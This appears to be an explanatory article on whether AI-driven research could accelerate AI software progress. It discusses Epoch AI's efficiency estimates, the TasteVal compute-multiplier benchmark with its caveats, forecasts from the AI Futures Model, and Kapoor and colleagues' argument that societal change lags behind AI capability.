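Even with a high r, progress may not speed up if AI researchers can't work together efficiently. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. The table above assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of useful research. If useful research grew only with the square root of their number, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

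### A few per cent compared with yearly progress

AI software has been improving far faster than AlphaEvolve's savings alone would suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the yearly improvement. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

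At Epoch AI's rate, a factor of 2.8 a year, a 1% saving equals three and a half days of ordinary progress. Matching a full year would take more than 100 such savings, compounded. A doubling like Klarna's equals eight months, but it applied to one company's model, and the change may have brought the code up to date with methods already known elsewhere.

The comparison mixes two kinds of efficiency. Google's faster kernel does the same training in less time, while Epoch AI measures how much computing a model needs to reach a given performance. A lab can have both gains, and they multiply. But most efficiency gains in AI training have come from changing what the computer does during training, while AlphaEvolve's published gains at Google come mostly from doing the same work faster.

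### How well AI does AI research

To find better training methods, an AI system has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one graphics processor, for up to 40 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task is the baseline.

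The result is expressed as a *compute multiplier*. If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours of processor time and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

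The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's result, did not accelerate in the same way. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends can differ because progress within a run usually slows. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a model that does slightly better early on can reach the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead.

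In the model behind r, a one-time 2.3-fold increase in research effort makes progress 2.3 times as fast at first. The advantage fades as the remaining discoveries get harder, and it leaves efficiency about 2.3^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain of about 50% for r = 0.5 and 130% for r = 1. For the acceleration to last, the multiplier on research effort has to keep rising.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. The probability that improving research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the multiplier grows as quickly in frontier research as on their tasks.

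That assumption could easily fail. The tasks need only one processor and come with a fast, accurate score, and AlphaEvolve also does best in that setting. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the data used to calculate it. The multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against people working under the same conditions.

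The AI systems' solutions also contained little that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of them. None had a component that was new to the literature, and most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. If progress in AI training ever stalls, as progress on the exponent of matrix multiplication did before the new lemma of October 2026, combining known methods may not be enough to restart it. But none of the human experts' solutions had a new component either, so the tasks may not require one. The October proofs also show that AI can produce new ideas in at least some fields.

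### Does faster research mean faster change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think that most tests measure only tasks that are easy to verify. In their own first test, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of research on problems that people had already chosen, so a model could do well on those problems and still fail to produce a worthwhile paper.

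Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of society's transformation depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years unless regulators and researchers find safe ways to shorten them. Software has similar delays. The libc++ library kept its outdated sorting routines for a decade or more.

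This argument is weaker for research inside an AI company, where the people who find an improvement often control the code it would change. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that developers might concentrate on automating AI research before looking for wider economic uses. AI software could then improve rapidly while most organisations had barely begun to change, and most people might not notice until later.
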